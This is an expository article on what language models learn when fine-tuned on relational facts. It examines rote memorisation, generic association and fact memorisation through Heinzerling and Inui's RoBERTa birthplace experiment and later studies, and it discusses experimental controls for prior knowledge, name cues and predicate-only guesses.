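# Rote memorisation, generic association and fact memorisation: what a language model learns when it is trained on relational facts

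## Relational facts and the three hypotheses

Rote memorisation, generic association and fact memorisation are three hypotheses about what a language model learns from sentences such as "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm". A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words given the text around them. After enough training on that sentence, it will almost always complete "Albert Einstein was born in ___" with "Ulm". It could do so because it has stored the wording (rote memorisation), a link between Einstein's name and Ulm's (generic association), or where Einstein was born (fact memorisation). *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2020) described the three as possible outcomes of an experiment with birthplaces and places of death. The hypotheses predict different answers when the question is reworded or asks where Einstein died.

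### Triples, templates and training

A relational fact states how two things are related. Databases often write such a fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object, as in (Albert Einstein, born in, Ulm). W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a web standard for such data, describes the predicate as standing for a binary relation, meaning one that holds between two things. That is why many papers on language models say "relation" where others say "predicate". Heinzerling and Inui, however, use "relation" as short for "relation triple", meaning the whole triple.

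A knowledge base is a collection of triples. Wikidata, a public knowledge base, covers millions of entities, such as people, places and works, and thousands of predicates. In the W3C data model, a term that appears in several triples is the same term each time, so a knowledge base has one Einstein, linked to Ulm by "born in" and to Princeton by "died in". A language model starts without this structure. Its input is text, and it can only learn through training that "Einstein" and "Albert Einstein" name one person, or that "was born in" and "is a native of" express one predicate.

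To train a model on triples, researchers first turn them into sentences with templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for subject and object, such as "S was born in O" or "S died in O". Heinzerling and Inui wrote one by hand for each of the 100 most frequent predicates in Wikidata and filled the slots with names. Some of the resulting sentences are stilted ("S is a twinned administrative body of O"), but each expresses only the triple it came from, whereas nobody can say exactly how many facts a Wikipedia article expresses. Where a subject had several objects for the same predicate, Heinzerling and Inui kept one arbitrarily, so that every query had a single right answer.

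Training usually has two stages, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, called pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining trains the model on a large amount of ordinary text, which for BERT was a collection of books and the English Wikipedia. Fine-tuning further adjusts the parameters that pretraining produced (the numbers inside the network that training changes), using a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, which here are the template sentences.

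BERT learns by filling in blanks. Devlin and colleagues picked 15 percent of the tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trained the model to recover them from the text on both sides. Other models, such as the GPT series, predict each token only from the text before it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this left-to-right prediction as a special case of filling in blanks, with everything to the right of the current position masked. With a template sentence, both kinds of training can teach the model to supply the missing object. A blank-filling model can complete "The city of ___ was Albert Einstein's birthplace", but a left-to-right model would have to name the city before reading whose birthplace it was. Researchers therefore tend to put the object at the end of the template when they use left-to-right models.

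Heinzerling and Inui trained the model until it filled 99 percent of the blanks correctly, or until 20 passes through the data had brought no improvement. They set aside no separate test sentences, which most machine learning needs to check whether a model also does well on examples it hasn't trained on. The aim here was storage, and a model can't work out Einstein's birthplace from other people's. The resulting score therefore measures only memorisation of the training sentences.

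### Can a language model serve as a knowledge base?

Interest in such scores goes back to Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), who asked in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* whether a model trained only on text could do some of the work of a database. To build a knowledge base, someone must decide in advance which predicates it will contain, and then software or people must extract the triples from text in several steps, each of which introduces errors. A language model needs neither, and it can be queried about any predicate that a sentence can express. By their deliberately simple definition, a model knows a fact if it can predict the masked object in a sentence that expresses the fact, such as "Dante was born in ___". They tested pretrained models without fine-tuning them.

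The definition can undercount or overcount the facts a model knows. Petroni and colleagues queried each predicate through one handwritten template. Because another template might have drawn out more, they regarded their scores as a lower bound on what the models knew. They compared this with a database that files a fact under "works for" and returns nothing to a user who asks for "is working for". The comparison covers only facts that the model has and the template misses. A model can also fill the blank correctly without having the fact. The same researchers noted that BERT might have "learned associations of objects with subjects from co-occurrence patterns", which is essentially generic association. If this is common, their scores are no longer a lower bound on knowledge of facts.

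Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) made the related argument in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* that language models cannot separate facts from correlations, and so cannot replace knowledge bases in general. When GPT-3 continues "Alan Turing was born in" with "London", a reader can interpret the result as the triple (Alan Turing, born in, London), but the reader supplies that structure. A knowledge base stores the triple as an entry that anyone can look up, list or delete, whereas the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. It will give a name for Turing's wife, though he never married. It is less clear whether their conclusion holds for a model trained directly on the facts in question, which is close to what the three hypotheses are about.

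Heinzerling and Inui thought the original test too narrow to settle the matter. It covered only about 21,000 entities, all with single-token names, so it could include "France" but not "United Kingdom". They proposed that a model used as a knowledge base must be able to store a large number of facts about a large number of entities, and that users must be able to query what it has stored. Given the size of the models and the effort of training, they wrote, "mere storage is not a compelling achievement", because a conventional knowledge base holds the same triples more compactly and without mistakes. A language model might, however, let people ask questions in their own words. Somebody who wants to know where Barack Obama comes from could ask in plain English, however they liked, instead of learning a database query language. This works only if the model learns something from a training sentence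 that it can still use when the wording changes, so its usefulness as a knowledge base depends on what it learns when it memorises a statement.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in much newer left-to-right models. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, they fine-tuned the models on invented facts and graded the ability to state a fact separately from the ability to use it. One of these facts is that Zorvathine, a made-up metal, melts when it gets cold. If a model is asked whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen and replies only that Zorvathine melts below a certain temperature, it earns credit under their lenient grading but not under the strict grading. Grading the two abilities separately is still not standard practice. *The Future of Facts* (2026) criticises the research literature for treating factual knowledge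 as one capability and measuring it by recall accuracy.

### What the answer depends on

The hypotheses are easiest to keep apart by asking what would have to change in a query for the answer to change. Write *w* for the exact string of the query, *s* for the subject it names and *p* for the predicate it expresses, however it words it. Then the object that the model retrieves is:

- under rote memorisation, a function of the whole string, *f*(*w*);
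- under generic association, a function of the subject alone, *g*(*s*);
- under fact memorisation, a function of the subject and the meaning of the predicate, *h*(*s*, *p*).

This notation simplifies what Heinzerling and Inui wrote in ordinary prose, which is a little looser. They describe rote memorisation as involving "little or no abstraction", so that even a small change to the query prevents recall, although the meaning stays the same. They do not say how small a change is enough. A model that can handle an extra comma but fails on a reworded sentence would still count as a rote memoriser for most purposes. If the definition allows recall to survive larger and larger changes, the hypothesis gradually becomes what one might call similarity-based recall, where a query retrieves the answer to whichever trained sentence it most resembles.

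The word "rote" can mislead here. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses it for learning by repetition, which describes how the model came to store something. The rote hypothesis is about what recall depends on afterwards, and a model could see a sentence a hundred times and still learn the fact. "Memorisation" also has more than one meaning. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) counts a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly. Research on factual questions generally uses the word for something more abstract, which *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) calls non-verbatim memorisation. Both senses apply to a model that completes "Albert Einstein was born in ___", so calling this memorisation doesn't specify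 which of the two has occurred.

In generic association, the model ignores the predicate. Heinzerling and Inui give the example of a model that predicts "Hawaii" whenever "Barack Obama" occurs in the query, regardless of the rest. They call this pathological, and for a user it is, but it can be a reasonable response to the training data. If Obama only appears together with Hawaii, the words "was born in" don't help the model fill the blank, so ignoring them causes no errors for training to correct. They therefore expected the behaviour to be most common where a subject appears mostly with one object.

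Fact memorisation requires the model to abstract over both predicates and entities. It has to treat "was born in", "is a native of" and "has as birthplace" as expressing the same relation, and it has to connect the different names of one person or place. Researchers vary the predicate's wording far more often than the subject's name. Nishida and colleagues object to this because a model that answers a question about Pelé may fail on the same question about Edson Arantes do Nascimento, the same footballer's full name. It is then hard to tell whether the model lacks the fact or only cannot retrieve it from that name, but either way it falls short of the full hypothesis. The hypothesis requires that the model retrieve the fact when queries are worded differently. It does not explicitly require that the model can reverse the fact to say who was born in Ulm, or draw conclusions from it.

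### Why recall of the training sentences cannot decide

Suppose a model trains on one sentence per person, always in the form "S was born in O", and then completes every sentence correctly. Each training string names one subject and one predicate, so a model that relies on the string and a model that relies on the subject and predicate will give the same completions. Each subject also has just one object, so a model that relies on the subject alone will give those completions too. In the notation above, *f*, *g* and *h* have identical values on every training sentence. All three hypotheses therefore predict a perfect score, and adding a million more people with one birthplace each would not help distinguish them.

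One way to distinguish generic association from the other two hypotheses is to train on a second fact about the same subject. Heinzerling and Inui call this a control fact, a triple with the same subject but a different predicate and a different object. For (Albert Einstein, born in, Ulm), their control is (Albert Einstein, died in, Princeton). A model that relies on the subject alone gives the same answer for both sentences, so it must get one wrong. If every person in the training data has one birthplace and a different place of death, pure generic association cannot score above 50 percent, even on the trained wording. Rote memorisation and fact memorisation both still predict a perfect score on that wording, and only a change of wording can distinguish them.

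The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for a model trained on both Einstein sentences. It assumes that the model had learned nothing about Einstein before this training and that, of the two towns, Ulm is more strongly linked to his name. "No recall" means that the training sentences supply no answer. The model will still guess a word, since it always assigns probabilities to possible next words.

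| Kind of query | Example | Rote memorisation | Generic association | Fact memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained wording | Albert Einstein was born in ___ | Ulm | Ulm | Ulm |
| Paraphrase | Albert Einstein's birthplace is ___ | No recall | Ulm | Ulm |
| Same subject, another trained predicate | Albert Einstein died in ___ | Princeton | Ulm (wrong) | Princeton |
| Same subject, untrained predicate | Albert Einstein took a doctorate in ___ | No recall | Ulm (wrong) | No recall |
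| Subject alone | Albert Einstein: ___ | No recall | Ulm | No particular object, as the query has no predicate |
| Untrained subject | Adam Doe was born in ___ | No recall | No recall | No recall |

The paraphrase tests for rote memorisation, and the query about Einstein's death in its trained wording tests for generic association. Neither query alone can distinguish fact memorisation from both alternatives, but a paraphrased query about his death, such as "Albert Einstein's place of death is ___", can. Rote memorisation predicts no recall, generic association predicts Ulm, and fact memorisation predicts Princeton. A researcher who paraphrased only birthplace sentences could mistake a generic association between two names for knowledge of where people were born.

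The query about Einstein's doctorate, which he took in Zurich, tests for a different symptom of generic association, which is producing "Ulm" when the prompt doesn't ask for his birthplace. Prompting with his name alone tests for the same symptom, but the result is harder to interpret for a left-to-right model because the training sentences also begin with his name. A rote memoriser might therefore produce "Ulm" by continuing with "was born in Ulm".

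Adam Doe, a person who never appeared in training, serves as a baseline. No hypothesis about storage predicts a stored answer for such a person, so any correct answers about him come from something other than a stored fact. The name is taken from *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to illustrate a model that outputs "London" because "London" often follows "was born in". That would be a predicate-only guess, which can be right by luck.

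The assumption that the model starts with no information about Einstein is false for any model pretrained on Wikipedia. Such a model may answer the paraphrase using what it learned during pretraining, and we would wrongly credit the fine-tuning sentence. This makes Einstein a poor example for measurement, though a convenient one for explanation. The invented facts used by O'Neill and colleagues largely avoid the problem, because the pretraining data cannot have included facts about a metal that does not exist.

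### Shares of cases

Heinzerling and Inui introduced their hypotheses as three outcomes, one of which they expected to see. But a model need not store every fact in the same way, so different hypotheses may hold for different facts. Training favours use of the predicate when the text mentions a person in a dozen connections, but not when the person occurs only once. Prashanth and colleagues make a similar argument about verbatim memorisation, which they divide into recitation of passages that the training text repeats many times, reconstruction of passages that follow a predictable pattern, and recollection of passages that are neither. Their categories differ from the three hypotheses, but the same objection applies to research that treats memorisation as one thing, because it will average over cases that have different causes.

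Saynova and colleagues raise the same problem with correct answers to factual queries. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may be recalling the fact, or may be applying a rule of thumb that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. They suspect that a typical set of correct completions mixes exact recall, such rules of thumb and guesses, and that studies which treat them all as recall are actually describing this mixture. Similarly, each of the three hypotheses is probably best read as true of some share of the facts a model has trained on.

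A model can use more than one of these mechanisms for the same fact. It might memorise both Einstein sentences by rote, and so complete them without error, but rely on the association between Einstein and Ulm when the wording is unfamiliar. It would then score perfectly on the trained sentences, including the control facts, and only paraphrases would reveal the generic association.

Two models can have the same average scores even if they have learned different things. Suppose one model has the facts proper for 30 percent of the people it trained on, pure rote memory for 50 percent, and the mixture just described for the other 20 percent. It completes all the trained sentences. When researchers paraphrase the queries about birthplace and place of death, it answers both correctly for the 30 percent and one of the two for the 20 percent, so it gets 40 percent of the queries right, ignoring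 lucky guesses. A second model, with the facts for 40 percent of people and rote memory for the rest, would get the same two scores. Researchers can tell the models apart only by counting the people for whom both paraphrased answers are correct, which is 30 percent for the first model and 40 percent for the second.

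## The experiment with birthplaces and places of death

Heinzerling and Inui presented this experiment at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2021. They used RoBERTa-base, a blank-filling model similar to BERT, with 125 million parameters. They trained it on sentences about the birthplaces and places of death of 100,000 people, then asked for the birthplaces in different words. The model completed 98 percent of the training sentences correctly, but its score on the reworded queries fell as low as 3 percent, depending on the wording. RoBERTa-base is tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of what models can do today. The study matters because it was designed to distinguish the three hypotheses, and because it only partly succeeds.

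### Statements and controls

The 100,000 main statements all followed the template "S was born in O". Heinzerling and Inui chose this predicate because it is one of the most frequent in Wikidata and holds for a wide variety of people and places. Variety matters because a model can answer some queries without storing anything about the subject. For example, given the predicate "is a", as in (Barack Obama, is a, human), a model would do well by answering "human" whenever the subject looked like a person's name, for instance two capitalised words. No rule that simple gives the birthplaces of 100,000 people, although a name can hint at a country and always answering "London" would sometimes be right. Heinzerling and Inui tested rewording only on births, with deaths as the control, so the results may not hold for predicates whose objects are easier to guess.

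The experiment also used 100,000 control facts from the template "S died in O". Each person's place of death had to differ from their birthplace, so people who died in the town where they were born were excluded. So were living people, such as Barack Obama, whom the paper often uses as an example. Place of death is a good control because the objects of both relations are places. If the control had been the person's occupation, a model could have linked Einstein to both "Ulm" and "physicist" and filled the blank with whichever fit, without using the information that the sentence was about his birth.

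The model had more than enough capacity to store these facts, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain its failures on reworded queries. In a separate experiment, Heinzerling and Inui found that a network of this size could memorise 1 million Wikidata triples with 95 percent accuracy, or 5 million with 79 percent.

RoBERTa produced a list of 64 numbers instead of the town's name. The researchers compared this list with the embedding of each Wikidata entity, a fixed list of numbers they had computed beforehand from the entity's names, description, type and other attributes. The entity with the closest embedding counted as the answer. Because each town has a single embedding, the model does not have to learn that different names can refer to the same town. Recall also has some tolerance to changes in the query. If a small change moves the output only slightly, the closest entity, and therefore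 the answer, will usually stay the same.

### Zero-shot transfer to other wordings

Some of the query variants changed only the punctuation. Others used patterns common in a Google collection of sentences that express relations, such as "S (b. 1970, O)". One was a question, and a few contained irrelevant or misleading words, as in "S was born in O, but died somewhere else". For every variant, Heinzerling and Inui generated 100,000 queries about the same people. They also wrote matching variants for the places of death.

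The table gives the scores for birthplaces under zero-shot transfer, in which the model has had no training on the variant.

| Query | Correct birthplaces |
|---|---|
| Trained wording, "S was born in O" | 98% |
| Trained wording with an ellipsis added | 95% |
| Trained wording with an exclamation mark added | about 90% |
| "S, who is from O" | 35% |
| A question | 32% |
| "S is from O" | 20% |
| Remaining paraphrases, including those with parentheses or the distractor "died" | 3–13% |

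Adding an exclamation mark made the model lose about 8,000 birthplaces, even though the mark has no bearing on where anyone was born. This would be strange if the model had stored the facts. But if it had needed the exact trained string, it would have lost nearly all the birthplaces. Similarity-based recall fits a loss of many birthplaces but not nearly all.

The scores for "S, who is from O" and "S is from O" are harder to interpret. The two phrases say the same thing about the person, but their scores differ by 15 percentage points, so something about the wording must matter apart from the meaning. However, neither phrase is a strict paraphrase of the training sentence. People often say they are from the place where they grew up, so a model that understood the predicates perfectly might still have reason to give a different town. The low scores on these two variants are therefore slightly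 weaker evidence against fact memorisation than they seem.

The query "S was born in O, but died somewhere else" contains the entire trained sentence and still asks for the birthplace, but Heinzerling and Inui place the variants with the distractor "died" in the group that scored 3 to 13 percent. A model that matched the trained string anywhere in the query would have done well here, as would one that had the fact and could parse the sentence. The word "died" may have pulled the answer towards the place of death, since a blank-filling model also reads the words after the blank. The model would then be responding to words associated with a predicate without working out which of them applied to the blank. The accuracy figure cannot confirm this, because it does not separate the place of death from other wrong answers.

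The year in the template "S (b. 1970, O)" presumably stayed at 1970 for everyone, including Einstein, because Heinzerling and Inui describe filling only the slots for subject and object. A false date of birth might confuse a model that knows something about the person. The lowest score in the range, 3 percent, may reflect little more than lucky guesses at large cities.

### Distance from the trained sentence

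Heinzerling and Inui noticed that transfer worked best for variants similar to the trained sentence, and measured the trend. RoBERTa computes a vector for each token in a sentence. They averaged these vectors to get one vector per sentence, then averaged the vectors of all 100,000 sentences from a template to get one vector per template. They measured the distance from the "S was born in O" vector to each variant's vector and correlated it with the variant's zero-shot accuracy. The correlation was −0.68, where −1 would mean that accuracy falls in a straight line as distance grows.

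In a simple linear model, a correlation of that size accounts for a little under half of the variation in accuracy (0.68 squared is 0.46). Each template contributes one data point, however many people it covers, so the estimate is based on few points and could have been noticeably different with other variants.

The trend supports their explanation of how transfer could work. They had suggested that if the model represents "Barack Obama is from ___" in nearly the same way as the memorised statement, the query might retrieve the memorised object. This mechanism is plausible, but it is hard to say which hypothesis it favours. Retrieval by similarity comes close to fact memorisation if two sentences have similar vectors because they mean the same thing, but it is similarity-based recall if the vectors are similar because the sentences share most of their words. These variants largely don't separate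 the two kinds of similarity, since the sentences with added punctuation keep both the meaning and the words. A better test would use queries that share the words of the training sentence but have a different meaning.

### Training on a few examples of the new wording

For variants that failed at first, Heinzerling and Inui also measured how much extra training the model needed. After it had memorised the original statements, they fine-tuned it on a small number of them in the new wording until it had memorised those too, then scored it on the whole set. Variants fairly close to the trained sentence worked well after 5 to 50 examples. Less similar variants needed up to 500 to reach 90 percent accuracy.

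The brief training used the new wording for only 500 of the 100,000 people, or half a percent, but afterwards the model could supply most of the other 99,500 birthplaces in that wording. This is probably the strongest evidence in the study against strict rote memorisation. If the model had stored 100,000 unrelated strings, practice on other people would not have helped it recall Einstein's birthplace. A small adjustment common to everyone was enough to make what RoBERTa had stored about him retrievable from a different sentence.

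It is less clear that the adjustment involved the meaning of the new sentence. The examples could have taught the model to treat one template as a code for the other, which might work just as well for a template made of nonsense words. Wu and colleagues later examined a related possibility by replacing the predicate with an artificial token. Fine-tuning on birthplaces could also lead the model to answer every query with a birthplace, so the adapted model would need its own control with queries about places of death.

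### The same network without pretraining

To find out what pretraining contributed, Heinzerling and Inui repeated the experiment with a network of the same design that started from random parameters. It still handled the variants most similar to the trained wording, but it needed more examples than pretrained RoBERTa for the moderately similar ones. For the least similar variants, its accuracy was as low as 1 to 4 percent even after 500 examples.

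In the storage experiments with the same kind of output, this network memorised 67 percent of 10 million statements, more than any of the other models, including pretrained RoBERTa. Yet it was much worse at answering reworded queries. A researcher who looked only at memorisation scores would have ranked the two models in the wrong order as knowledge bases that people could query in their own words.

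Some of the failure is unsurprising, because a network trained only on "was born in" and "died in" sentences cannot have learned that "is from" has anything to do with birth. The result after 500 examples of the new wording with the correct answers is more telling, because the network memorised those examples but what it learned barely transferred to the remaining people. This looks more like pure rote memorisation than anything else in the study. It also counts against generic association in this network, because a direct link from Einstein's name to Ulm should still work when the words around the name change.

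Pretraining gives RoBERTa knowledge of English and some knowledge of people, and the comparison removes both at once. The better transfer could come from knowing that "is from" and "was born in" are related, or some of the correct answers could come from birthplaces that RoBERTa had already learned from text such as Wikipedia. Heinzerling and Inui's conference poster illustrates how unreliable such knowledge was in models of the time, with BERT's predictions that Obama was born in "Chicago", on "Earth", and on the island of "Hawaii". If a model was this inconsistent about an American president, earlier knowledge seems unlikely to explain most of the 35,000 birthplaces RoBERTa got right with "S, who is from O". It could still explain some of them, but the study did not test people left out of the training data, which would show how many.

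### Does the conclusion follow?

Heinzerling and Inui took their results as evidence that pretraining helps models handle paraphrased queries, and that models can memorise facts "beyond mere rote memorization and generic association". The claim about pretraining holds up well, whichever part of pretraining is responsible. The claim about fact memorisation needs an argument that rules out both rote memorisation and generic association, and the evidence against each comes from different queries.

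The evidence against generic association comes from the control facts, which limit a model that ignores the predicate to 50 percent on the 200,000 statements. RoBERTa scored 98 percent, which leaves 4,000 errors. The model must have made at least one error for each person where it relied on the name alone, so it can have done this for at most 4,000 people, or 4 percent. For the trained wording, this rules out generic association as the general explanation, but not rote memorisation, which would produce the same score.

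The controls are much weaker on the reworded queries, which are meant to rule out rote memorisation. The 50 percent ceiling applies only to births and deaths taken together, and the scores in the table cover births alone. A model that always answered with the person's birthplace would get every birth query right and every death query wrong. Heinzerling and Inui found similar results for deaths, so the model does not seem to have favoured one kind of place that heavily. But very different behaviours could produce similar scores for births and deaths.

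A paraphrase score below 50 percent does not rule out generic association. The model completed "S, who is from O" correctly 35 percent of the time. If it also scored 35 percent on the matching query about deaths, it might have retrieved both towns for 35 percent of the people and neither for the rest. Or it might have answered both queries with the same town for 70 percent of the people, giving the birthplace for half of them and the place of death for the other half, and failed on the remaining 30 percent. Both cases produce the same scores, but in the second the model never used the predicate.

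Let *b* be the share of people whose birthplace the model gets right in some new wording, and *d* the share whose place of death it gets right in the matching wording. The share for whom it gets both right is at least *b* + *d* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *b* and *d*. With an exclamation mark added, the model gets 90 percent of birthplaces right. If it also gets 90 percent of places of death right, it must have distinguished the two for at least 80 percent of the people. For "S, who is from O", which scores 35 percent, again assuming equal scores, the range is 0 to 35 percent. The minimum is only informative when scores are high, and the variants with high scores are nearly identical to the trained wording. Heinzerling and Inui report no higher score than 35 percent for a variant with different words.

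This doesn't make generic association the better explanation. In its pure form, it predicts the same town for every query about a person, so the scores should hardly vary between variants, but they range from 3 to 95 percent. It also predicts that the scores for births and deaths add up to 100 percent, if the model always gives one of the person's two towns. For the worst variants, the birth scores are at most 13 percent. If the death scores were about as low, the sum would be at most about 26 percent, so the model could have relied on the name alone for no more than about a quarter of the people. Generic association could then explain every correct answer to these variants, but not how the model answers for most people. The paper does not include a breakdown of the wrong answers, which would help to settle how often generic association occurs.

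The model could therefore still be using rote memory for the trained sentences and generic association for some unfamiliar wordings. Similarity-based recall fits the results at least as well. It would give near-perfect scores on the training sentences, slightly lower scores with extra punctuation, and a steep decline as the wording moves further from the training sentences.

Fact memorisation also requires abstraction over entities, which the experiment barely tests. The queries used each person's name exactly as it appeared in training, and because of the embeddings, the model did not have to handle alternative names for places. A perfect score on every variant would therefore have shown only that the model could recognise a predicate in different words.

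Heinzerling and Inui concluded that language models can serve as knowledge bases if researchers add a component for representing entities. On their poster, they wrote more cautiously that pretrained models can handle paraphrased queries "but it's brittle". That description seems to me too favourable for the zero-shot results and about right for the results after a few hundred examples.

### A newer model and invented people

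In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Heinzerling, Inui and colleagues returned to the question with a larger model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a left-to-right model with about 3 billion parameters, on short biographies of 10,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as the person's birth city, university and employer. After training, the model correctly completed 98.7 percent of the statements but correctly answered only 0.2 percent of direct questions about the same facts. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 2.8 percent.

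Llama, a much larger model, thus scored far below RoBERTa's 32 percent on questions. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Llama had to write out the exact answer, while RoBERTa's output only had to be closer to the right entity than to any other. Each of Llama's facts was also part of a six-sentence biography, and because the people were invented, Llama had no earlier knowledge of them. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that RoBERTa had trouble with rewording only because of its size.

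Variety in training seems to matter more. RoBERTa saw each fact in only one wording, which does little to make a model learn the fact separately from the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on the biographies first and then on questions about half of the people, it answered 35.9 percent of questions about the other half. When they mixed the biographies and questions from the start, it answered 74.7 percent. O'Neill and colleagues likewise found that varied recall and paraphrase prompts helped their models use a fact more flexibly than repeating one statement of it did.

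The Llama scores, unlike RoBERTa's paraphrase scores, are higher than a model could achieve by ignoring the predicate and giving the same object for every question about a person. With six different objects per person, such a model could score at most one in six, or about 17 percent. Both training methods exceeded this on people whose questions the model had never seen. But the six facts are mostly of different kinds, among them a date, a city and a blood type, so a model that only linked a person to all six objects could often choose the right one from the kind of answer the question called for. The older experiment was stricter in this respect, because the kind of answer does not help a model choose between two towns such as Ulm and Princeton.

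## Controls for the explanations that remain

Control facts provide evidence against only one alternative to fact memorisation, generic association. A model can also answer a reworded query correctly because it had learned the fact before training, the answer can be inferred from the person's name, the answer is a likely object for the predicate, or the query resembles a trained sentence. If the model is first given a few examples of the new wording, the correct answer may also come from those examples. Each explanation needs its own control, but a single experiment can include several controls.

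### Prior knowledge

Researchers can avoid most prior knowledge by training on facts that did not exist when the model was pretrained. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names for people, books and places, then paired each name at random with an object, usually a real one. Their model learned, for instance, that the capital of Kalindor is Nowy Targ, which is really a town in Poland. Before training, the model never wrote the right object, but when it had to choose from 100 options, it was right 5 percent of the time on one set of wordings, compared with 1 percent by chance. This may be because it could rule out some options without any information about the subject. For a question about who wrote a book, the wrong answers included "neutron star" and "Lutheran". Testing the model before training is therefore worthwhile even when the facts are invented.

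When the facts are real, it is essential to test the model on them before fine-tuning. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, used facts from biomedical and academic databases, most of them obscure, and found that six models could already answer 3.8 to 6.0 percent of the questions before fine-tuning. For their main experiments, they discarded every question the model could already answer. This is safer than subtracting the initial score from the final score, because fine-tuning may also make old knowledge easier to retrieve.

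A single wording can miss a fact that the model knows, so the test should use several. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, which sorts facts by how well the model knows them and keeps only the highly known and the unknown. Because the model already knows the first group, its accuracy on those facts after training measures how well it has adapted to the task format. If it can answer a new wording for known facts but not for newly trained ones, the failure comes from how it stored the new facts, not from the wording.

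Training on invented facts can improve a model's answers even when the model hasn't learned the facts themselves. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that training on realistic documents about fictional events reliably improved answers to questions about them, but that some of the improvement may have come from the general distribution of the fictional data. A model that has learned what tends to happen in an invented world can make better guesses about events it has never read about. Researchers can measure this effect by leaving some of the invented people out of training and asking the model about them too.

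### Names that give the answer away

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) describes an imaginary quiz contestant who correctly says that the native language of the actor Jean Marais was French. If the contestant then says "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the first answer no longer looks like knowledge. BERT gave the same two answers, and also answered Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, both French-speaking actors.

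To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues took the test that Petroni and colleagues had used and removed questions in which the subject's name hinted at the answer. Their first filter deleted a question if the name contained the answer, as "Apple Watch" contains the name of its maker, Apple. This removed 12 percent of all questions and 81 percent of those about manufacturers. For questions about people, a second filter had BERT complete sentences such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", once for each part of the person's name, and deleted the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three predictions. BERT-base scored 29.2 percent on the original questions, 22.3 percent after the first filter and 20.2 percent after both.

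The deleted questions seem to have been easy mainly because of the subjects' names, rather than easier in general. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that received a vector computed from Wikipedia in place of the subject's name, so it could not read the name. Its score fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 percent when the questions were removed. BERT may still have known some of the deleted facts. For example, it could have learned that Marais spoke French and also been able to guess it from his name, and a correct answer is consistent with both.

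Invented names do not remove this problem. Saynova and colleagues queried GPT-2 XL, a left-to-right model with 1.5 billion parameters, about people whose names came from a fantasy name generator. It gave "Ukraine" as Serok Nuvrome's country of citizenship in response to six different wordings of the query. Agreement across paraphrases, which researchers often treat as a sign that a model has a fact, can therefore occur when there is no fact. The study's filters for name cues also missed some cases, such as a link between the invented Nina Schopenhauer and philosophy. Earlier studies had used 1,209 correct completions to examine how GPT-2 XL recalls real facts, and Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of these probably relied on such cues.

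A better control is to assign the objects at random, as Wu and colleagues did. A guess based on the name will then be right only by chance. If the training data put the birthplace of a Hirashima Hideyoshi in Peru and the model answers with a Japanese city, it is probably going by the name. Without random assignment, name cues could produce correct answers and go undetected.

### Predicate-only guesses

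A predicate-only guess, the reverse of generic association, would be a function of *p* alone in the notation used for the three hypotheses. Researchers can test for it by hiding the subject and checking whether the answers change.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, did this with BERT-large. They gave it sentences with two blanks, such as "___ was born in ___", and recorded what it predicted for the second. For more than half of the predicates they tested, these predictions correlated at above 0.6 with the ones BERT made when given real subjects. They concluded that BERT was mostly guessing from the predicate, with some guidance from the subject.

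Cao and colleagues also built a new set of questions in which every possible answer to a predicate was correct equally often. The five most common answers to each predicate covered 48 percent of the original questions but only 8 percent of the new ones. BERT's five most frequent answers still made up 52 percent of its predictions on the new questions, compared with 58 percent on the original ones, and its accuracy fell from 30 to 16 percent. For questions about where people worked, the wrong predicate, "S was born in O", scored 40 percent and the right one, "S used to work in O", scored only 11 percent, because the usual completions of the wrong one happened to match the test answers.

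This finding comes from a 2018 model that had not been fine-tuned on the facts in question, so it is a poor guide to how current models behave. The method is still useful, with two adjustments. The first is for left-to-right models, which have no blank to put in the subject's place. Saynova and colleagues replaced the subject with "He", "She" or "It", but a pronoun can change the kind of answer that seems to fit. GPT-2 XL gave London as the place where an invented band, Oasis of Prejudice, was founded. With a pronoun as the subject, its completions were mostly years, so the filter did not flag "London" as a guess. Using many untrained names instead of a pronoun would keep the question the same, and averaging over them would reduce the effect of any one name.

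The second adjustment accounts for new guesses that the model can learn during fine-tuning. A model trained on 100,000 real birthplaces will learn that London is common, so testing it with hidden subjects only before training is not enough. Researchers can repeat the test afterwards, or assign each town to the same number of people. With 1,000 equally common towns, a guess based on the predicate alone would be right for one person in 1,000.

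Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) used a more general version of the same idea in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*. To find phrases that a model could complete only from memory, such as "crying over spilt ___", they required that the last word be predictable only from the whole phrase. They removed an idiom if most of the four models they consulted could predict its last word from a fragment, or if that word was too similar to another in the phrase, as "dogs" is to "cats" in "raining cats and dogs". This requirement is too strict for facts, because it would also exclude answers that are still predictable when the prompt is reworded. For facts, the answer should instead depend on both the subject and the predicate, however they are worded.

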